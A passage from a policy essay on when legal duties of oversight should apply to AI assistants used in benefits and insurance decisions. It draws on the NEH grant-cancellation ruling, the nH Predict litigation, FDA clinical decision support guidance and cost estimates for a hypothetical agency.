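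That seems right, and this part of the ruling is the most likely to matter elsewhere. An agency should not be able to avoid responsibility for a reason by getting software to write it. The tax office in *Pintarich* did disown its letter, but the question there was whether anyone had made a decision, whereas in the grants case nobody doubted that the government had cancelled the grants.

If McDonald had put the same question to ChatGPT himself and signed the results, the argument about DOGE's authority would not have applied, but the arguments about speech and equality still would have. If he had instead asked whether each project was good value and signed the answers without reading them, none of the ruling's three grounds would clearly have applied.

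The grantees also argued under the APA that it was arbitrary to cancel grants in bulk without considering each one, which is closer to a complaint about careless use of AI. McMahon did not decide this argument, because the grantees had already won and recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear it. The ruling therefore doesn't establish how carefully an official has to check a machine's answers when the question is lawful and the official has the authority to decide. Ms Rudd's claim raises that issue, and *Peko-Wallsend* helps her more than the NEH case does.

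### What courts can catch when a trigger fails

The NEH case is still a useful test of judicial review, because rules on automated decisions might well not have applied to it. Article 22 of the GDPR and Colorado's Act cover only the processing of personal data, but Fox gave ChatGPT descriptions of projects, many of them run by institutions. The White House memorandum on high-impact AI appeared only in the month of the cancellations. Even under a broader law, an agency could have said that ChatGPT had only sorted descriptions for people who then made the decisions.

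McMahon could examine the whole process, including the short descriptions that went into ChatGPT and the question Fox asked about them, so she did not need to settle whether its answers were decisions, recommendations or something less. No one at NEH had to classify the tool correctly beforehand either, and the acting chairman did not know about it.

Courts can also examine material that rules triggered only by decisions or recommendations would not cover. The reasoning in *Peko-Wallsend* could apply to the summary of Ms Rudd's file. The answer about seated work could matter too, because an official who misunderstands the legal test makes an error of law whether or not the misunderstanding came from a chatbot.

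### Why the evidence was so hard to get

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the administrative record, the material a court uses to review an agency's decision. None mentioned generative AI or explained how the grants were selected. In July 2025, before the plaintiffs had obtained any further evidence, McMahon found that they were unlikely to show that DOGE had acted without authority. Ten months later, she granted them judgment on the same claim.

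The new evidence was decisive, because without it the court would have had only termination notices with McDonald's name at the bottom. In December 2025 the judge found the record incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she also overruled the government's objections to depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath. The government produced about 3,700 more documents but withheld 96 as privileged, and in February she ordered it to hand those over too.

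In American law, as McMahon explained, the record includes everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". Ms Rudd's summary and the unedited draft should therefore be part of it, and so should the instruction that produced them if an official relied on the result. But the agency normally assembles the record itself, and it may not think of a summary as evidence or may not have kept it. The ChatGPT answers survived because Fox had pasted them into a spreadsheet. If he had read them on the screen and typed only "cancel", the reasons might have been lost.

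Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had also used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some messages were lost. The scholarly associations asked McMahon to penalise the government for the loss. She refused because they had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to hide evidence. A party with a weaker case could lose because similar messages were missing, and still be unable to prove that they were deleted deliberately.

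### A remedy that comes late

Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, was to receive $60,000 for a book on the antiquities trade. Her grant was meant to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and she says NEH had required her to take a year's leave. McMahon gave judgment one week after the grant period ended. McMahon's earlier order had suspended the cancellations and stopped the government from giving the money to anyone else, but it did not directly require NEH to pay.

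The final judgment orders the government to withdraw the cancellations and permanently bars it from enforcing them. On 6 July 2026 the government appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Second Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and the case was still open in late August. A higher court could overturn the ruling or uphold it on narrower grounds. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

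The grantees also had advantages that few benefit claimants have. More than 1,400 of them had lost money through one process, so they could sue as a group. National associations supported the case, and over $100 million was at stake. A single disability claim would rarely justify months of arguments about missing documents. Many claimants first go to an appeal tribunal, which can be quicker and may look at the medical evidence afresh. The tribunal could therefore award Ms Rudd her benefit without anyone learning why the agency had refused it.

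If she went to court instead and won, the judge would normally send the claim back to the agency for a new decision. Another caseworker would then open her file and could first see the same two-page summary, unless the judge or the agency had dealt with the cause of the mistake.

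## Where a duty of oversight could attach

A court that overturns Ms Rudd's refusal can act only after she has gone months without the benefit. Her agency could have owed her a duty much earlier, for instance when it bought the assistant or when Mr Firth opened the summary. Lawmakers could attach such a duty to:

- the final decision
- a stated degree of influence
- a list of tasks
- the stakes of the field, whatever the tool does
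- measured reliance on the tool
- the records of its use
- whether the reader can check the basis of its advice.

Four uses of an assistant in a benefits office make a reasonable test of any rule for when a duty of oversight applies. The assistant might polish a letter that an official has finished, summarise a file, answer a legal question, or rank claims so that officials open some before others. A good rule would require very little oversight of the polishing. It would cover the other three uses, because an official can't easily see what a summary omitted, which exception an answer left out, or why a claim is at the bottom of the list.

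### Decisions, influence and lists of tasks

If the duty attaches to the final decision, as in Article 22 of the GDPR, all four uses normally fall outside it because an official signs the letter. Ranking might be covered if it delayed someone badly enough. An inspector can see who signed, but needs much more evidence to tell whether that person considered the claim.

What a trigger based on influence covers depends heavily on its wording. Canada's term "assists" could cover all four uses, perhaps even the polishing. Colorado's Act lists ranking as a form of influence but excludes tools that people use solely to route information, so whether it covers the ranked queue is debatable, and it probably doesn't cover the plain summary.

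An agency can use a list of tasks to classify a tool before anyone uses it. Under the EU AI Act, polishing text is exempt, while ranking claims by eligibility is high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines also classify legal answers about a specific case as high-risk, but exempt a neutral summary even if it leaves out page 812. An inspector can check the provider's description of the tool against the tool's settings and marketing, which is easier than working out what influenced Mr Firth.

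### The stakes of the field: health insurance

A legislature can also regulate every tool used in a field where mistakes are serious. The rules for American health insurance come close to this, and they require a qualified person to make or review refusals of care.

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The insurer decides whether care is medically necessary and therefore covered. In *AI-Generated Denials*, Ziegler (2026) argues that insurers' use of AI has made these decisions less accurate and more opaque, and that the government should demand more information from insurers.

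*§ 42.422.566 Organization determinations*, a federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw, requires a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review a case before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. It does not require the same review for approvals. This is a sensible way to limit costs, since patients rarely need protection from care their doctor ordered.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare Advantage, updated its coverage rules for 2024 and a month later explained how they apply to AI (Reed Smith's *CMS confirms Medicare Advantage organizations may use AI in making coverage* (2024)). Insurers may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions, but an algorithm may not determine coverage "based on a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history" (CMS, quoted in AAMC's *CMS addresses use AI Medicare Advantage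 plans*). CMS later proposed specific guardrails for AI in prior authorisation, the approval that insurers require before some treatments, but left them out of its final rule in April 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS tables GLP-1, AI prior auth policies in Medicare Advantage final rule*.

California passed SB 1120 in September 2024. It covers AI, algorithms and any "other software tool" that health plans and disability insurers use to review care. Under the law, only a licensed physician or health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary (DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024)). Californian law already left that decision to licensed professionals, so the larger change was to regulate the tool (preamble to the bill, California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024)). AGORA's *California SB 1120*,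 an entry in a database of AI laws, lists duties on clinical criteria, discrimination, transparency and auditing.

Requiring a human decision would do little for Ms Rudd, because a human did refuse her claim. A law could impose other duties, such as testing, for every tool that officials use on benefit claims. It would then cover all four uses, and an inspector would only need a list of the software in the claims office. But the agency would have to test a grammar checker as thoroughly as a ranking system.

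### A tool described as a guide

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. This account comes from Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. The tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay in care by comparing them with about six million others, so it is closer to a risk score than to a language model.

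In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group calls nH Predict a "care support tool". Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who may approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide individually and, according to the company, do not rely on nH Predict.

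However, coordinators also use the tool to help choose when to review a patient's stay. Suppose the tool predicts 16 days, and the coordinator therefore schedules a review for day 15. The doctor never sees the prediction, applies the Medicare criteria honestly, and ends coverage. If the coordinator had scheduled the review a week later, the patient might have had another week of care. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, which may be true. But a rule that covered only the doctor's decision would not cover any effect the tool had on timing, just as a rule about refusals would not cover the label on Ms Rudd's letter.

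Managers can also make staff follow a prediction without showing it to the doctors. Potter recounts reports that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The lawsuit's often-quoted "90% error rate" is weaker evidence. It is the share of appeals that succeeded, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed, probably with stronger cases than the rest.

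The judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrode them. The remaining claims concern the insurer's promise, in its own documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court can examine who decided because of that written promise, but Ms Rudd has no such contract with her agency.

In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also requires records of how the company evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and of its internal AI review board's oversight. The company may withhold the source code, data and rules. The order is a useful guide for inspectors, because they may learn more about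 who decides from staff targets than from the algorithm.

The order also cites a Senate investigation that found the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company started using both at the same time, the increase could be due to the tool, to new staff and policies, or to both.

No court has decided whether the plaintiffs are right. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) set a trial-ready date of December 2027. In September the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later still (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

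### Measured reliance

An agency could measure whether a tool changes outcomes and take on oversight duties only if it does. Using a tool to polish drafts would probably not trigger these duties, but using one whose summaries led to more refusals would. The advantage of this test is that it relies on evidence of the tool's effects rather than a description of the tool.

Small effects take many claims to detect. Suppose officials refuse 40% of claims without summaries and 42% with them. By the usual statistical standards, the agency would need about 9,500 claims in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An increase to 45% would need about 1,500 in each. A large agency could gather either number, but a small one might never have enough claims.

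The trial also has to expose claimants to the tool before anyone knows whether the duty applies, and its overall result can hide wrongful refusals if wrongful grants offset them. It makes sense to require measurement from an agency that already uses a tool, but measurement can't be the only trigger for tests that should come before the tool is used.

An agency could evade the duty by measuring how often staff agree with the assistant instead of how much it influences their decisions. An inspector should therefore ask for the individual results and for proof that the agency assigned claims at random.

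### Records

A duty to keep records would cover all four uses without requiring anyone to classify them. For each claim, the agency would store the instruction, a list of the documents the assistant received, its output, the software version and any draft. California's SB 524 requires something similar for police reports.

If the tool polished a letter, the record would be the text before and after. It would usually reveal little of interest, but a tribunal could check whether the tool had removed "on balance". Ms Rudd could see from the record of a summary that the physiotherapist's note was missing. The record of a legal answer would show the exception that the answer left out, and the record of a ranking would show why her claim was at the bottom, if the tool produced a reason or the agency kept the label.

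Keeping records doesn't stop Mr Firth from signing a bad refusal. The records help claimants only if they can get them without two years of litigation, so the letter should mention that the records exist. An inspector could pick 50 decided claims and check whether each has a complete record, without needing a theory of how the assistant influenced the decision.

### Whether the reader can check the basis

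American law on medical devices has used this test since 2016. Some software advises doctors on diagnosis or treatment, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, which can mean that a company needs its clearance before selling it. Congress freed software from those rules if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not process medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a sensor system.
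- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's 2022 interpretation of these conditions drew criticism, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes. The agency issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the January changes as incremental.

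The FDA has changed how it treats software that gives a single answer. It still thinks a specific directive fails the third condition, because a directive does more than support a doctor's judgement. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. Software may therefore recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider. It may also predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and test results, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours remains a regulated device.

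The shorter-term prediction leaves a doctor less time to check it. According to National Law Review, the FDA has removed most of the language under which urgent uses automatically failed the third condition, and now deals with urgency mainly under the fourth. The agency reasons that a doctor making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the developer state who should use the software, for which patients, and what input it requires. The developer should explain in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should include relevant facts and any gaps, such as missing or corrupted data. These recommendations apply even to proprietary software, and a developer can follow them without publishing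 the code. Loomis received much less information than this about his COMPAS score.

The fourth condition is easy to adapt to a benefits assistant, and it distinguishes between the four uses rather well. The assistant itself is not a medical device, because Mr Firth isn't diagnosing or treating anyone.

An official who wrote a letter can check every change the assistant made to it. He can also check a legal answer if it comes with the full passage of guidance and he has five minutes. The answer in Mr Firth's case came with only a link, and it left out a qualification that appeared two paragraphs below the linked passage. A strict version of the test should therefore require the tool to display the whole rule.

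A duty to oversee how an assistant ranks cases would not work, because an official can't open 10,000 claims to check that they are in the right order. The FDA accepts software that gives doctors a prioritised list of treatments, but a doctor can read all ten items on such a list.

Summaries are the difficult case because the FDA's test, applied literally, can miss what they leave out. The FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can meet the third condition. It also wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". Ms Rudd's draft refusal would fail this test because the assistant wrote it from a summary that left out the physiotherapist's note. The summary itself would pass, even though it caused the problem, because its input was the complete file.

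A small change would fix this. The basis for a summary should include everything the tool selected from, and the test should be whether the official can review that material in the time available. An official could review three pages but not 1,140. The FDA's point about urgent decisions also applies to a caseworker with a long queue, who likewise lacks the time to check.

This trigger also gives developers a better incentive than Colorado's exclusion, which rewards them for deleting a suggested outcome. A company could avoid a rule about checking only by showing the full legal passage or listing conflicting medical opinions side by side.

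People who can check a model's output may not do so, as shown by the doctors who missed errors in drafted replies. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. An inspector could run a similar test by planting a mistake in a closed file, giving ten caseworkers their usual time to review it, and counting how many find the mistake.

### The seven points compared

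| Duty attaches to | Uses it catches | What it misses | How to evade it | What an inspector could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Perhaps ranking | The other three | Add a signature | Who signed |
| Degree of influence | Depends on the wording; often ranking | Plain summaries, in Colorado | Remove the suggested outcome | Whether the output proposes one, and what else the official opened |
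| List of tasks | Ranking by eligibility, case-specific legal answers | "Neutral" summaries, polishing | Describe the tool as preparatory | Instructions, marketing and settings |
| Stakes of the field | All four | Software that the agency doesn't count as part of the field | Buy it as general office software | The list of tools in the claims office |
| Measured reliance | Any use that visibly changes outcomes | Small effects, and errors that cancel out | Measure agreement instead | Trial data and random assignment |
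| Records | All four | Nothing on paper, but it prevents no mistakes by itself | Use a tool that keeps no log | Whether each claim has a complete record |
| Checkable basis | Ranking, long summaries, legal answers without the full rule | Polishing, and errors that officials could check but don't | Add links nobody has time to open | Whether officials find a planted mistake |

A test is better if it leaves out the use of an assistant to polish text. Tests based on the stakes of the field and on records cover the most uses. Treating a whole field alike is burdensome if the duties are heavy, whereas keeping a record takes little work. The test of a checkable basis comes closest to addressing the harm in Ms Rudd's claim, but it is also the most likely to require judgement, because an inspector has to decide how much time a caseworker really has.

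### Assistants nobody approved

All of this assumes the agency knows which tools its staff use. Suppose the agency has no assistant, and Mr Firth photographs thirty pages of the file and asks a chatbot on his own phone for a summary. His refusal would look like any other. The intern who used ChatGPT for Judge Neals's withdrawn order did so against the judge's rules.

Some triggers would still apply legally, though in practice nobody would know. A rule about decisions or influence can cover what an official did with any software, and SB 1120's "other software tool" is broad enough to include a phone. A trigger based on a list of tasks is less likely to apply, because the chatbot's provider never intended it for benefits decisions and the agency never bought it. The duty to keep records is not met at all, because the only record is in Mr Firth's private account, along with Ms Rudd's medical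 history.

The privacy problem alone makes a ban necessary, but a ban also gives staff a reason to hide their use of these tools. The agency could add a compulsory question to the form officials sign for each decision, asking which tools they used. Answering takes five seconds, and an official is easier to discipline for a false answer than for breaching a forgotten policy. Inspectors could also ask officials to explain a few recent refusals using the file, which would expose anyone who had read only a summary, whether it came from an assistant on their phone or from a colleague.

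An approved tool that works well probably helps more than either, because most people who paste a file into a chatbot just want to finish their work. Strict rules can make the problem worse. If staff need two forms and a supervisor's signature to use the agency's own assistant, they will be more tempted to use a chatbot on their phones, which also leaves the claimant without a log.

### The case against wide triggers

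Opponents of wide triggers for a duty of oversight can point to considerable experience. McCarty (2026) writes in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the FDA's 2022 guidance "set a dismal record for pushback". Colorado repealed its first AI Act before it took effect.

Their best argument is about tools that agencies never buy. Ms Rudd can complain about a bad summary, but nobody complains when a two-year approval process discourages the agency from buying a search tool that would have found page 812. The child-welfare score in Colorado appears to have reduced injuries to children, so a rule that delayed it by a year would have left more children injured, and nobody could have identified which injuries the delay had caused.

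Broad rules can also make oversight worse. If every translation and spelling correction needs an assessment, staff will write one assessment and copy it. Inspectors then spend their time on several hundred nearly identical documents and give the ranking system the same attention as the spellchecker. Detailed records could deter officials from asking a sensible question about the law, because they wouldn't want a tribunal to see that they had needed to ask.

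Another argument is that it would be unfair to hold a machine to a standard that tired people never had to meet. Without the assistant, Mr Firth might have had an hour for the file and missed the same page, and no law would have required the agency to test how often he did that.

These arguments are strong against a wide trigger with heavy duties but much weaker against one with light duties. The last argument is a reason to test caseworkers as well as the tool. If summaries leave out important evidence in 15% of files, and caseworkers with an hour to read each file miss it in 30%, the agency should use the summaries and can cite those results to explain why.

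### Graded duties and their cost

A law could require brief records whenever an assistant is used on a claim, and nothing more if the assistant only polishes text. Where the stakes are high and officials can't readily check the basis for the tool's output, the law could also require the agency to test the tool before using it and again when the software changes. An agency could avoid these additional duties by making its tool easier to check. As under the Medicare rule, the most demanding duty could apply only to refusals.

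To estimate the cost, suppose Ms Rudd's agency decides 100,000 claims a year and refuses 40,000. The figures below are assumptions for an invented agency and cover only staff time.

| Duty | How the agency does it | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and disclose records | 2,000 requests at 30 minutes each | 1,000 |
| Test legal answers | Write and check 300 questions with known answers | 300 |
| Test the ranking | Read 900 low-ranked claims for 10 minutes each | 150 |
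| Test summaries | Compare 200 with the full files, and give caseworkers an hour on each for comparison | 7,800 |
| Check before refusing | Search the file for contrary evidence for 10 minutes | 6,700 |

The total is nearly 16,000 hours, equal to about ten full-time posts or nine and a half minutes per claim. The Home Office's pilot saved 23 minutes per asylum case, so similar savings would make up for that time with more than half left over. The savings might differ, but an assistant probably saves more time on a long medical file than on a 50-page transcript.

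Storage would cost little. If each claim produced 50 kilobytes of instructions and text, a year's records would fit on a cheap memory stick, though the agency would have to protect them as carefully as the medical files. Answering requests is the main expense, and it could fall if the agency sent the summary with each refusal.

Reading the files accounts for almost half the total, because the estimate assumes that all 200 are as long as Ms Rudd's. Checking fewer would save money but give a less precise result. If 30 of 200 summaries left out important evidence, the true rate would probably be between 10% and 20%, which is precise enough to choose between two tools but not to detect a slight improvement. The agency would also have to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier replaced the model, and each repeat would add nearly five minutes per claim that year. The agency can reuse the legal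 questions at almost no cost until the law changes.

Small agencies have a harder problem, because the tests take the same time however many claims an agency decides. For an agency that decides 5,000 claims a year, the tests alone would take about 100 minutes per claim, far more than the assistant is likely to save. Twenty such agencies with similar files could share one set of tests and reduce that to five minutes per claim, but they would have to use the same assistant with the same instructions.
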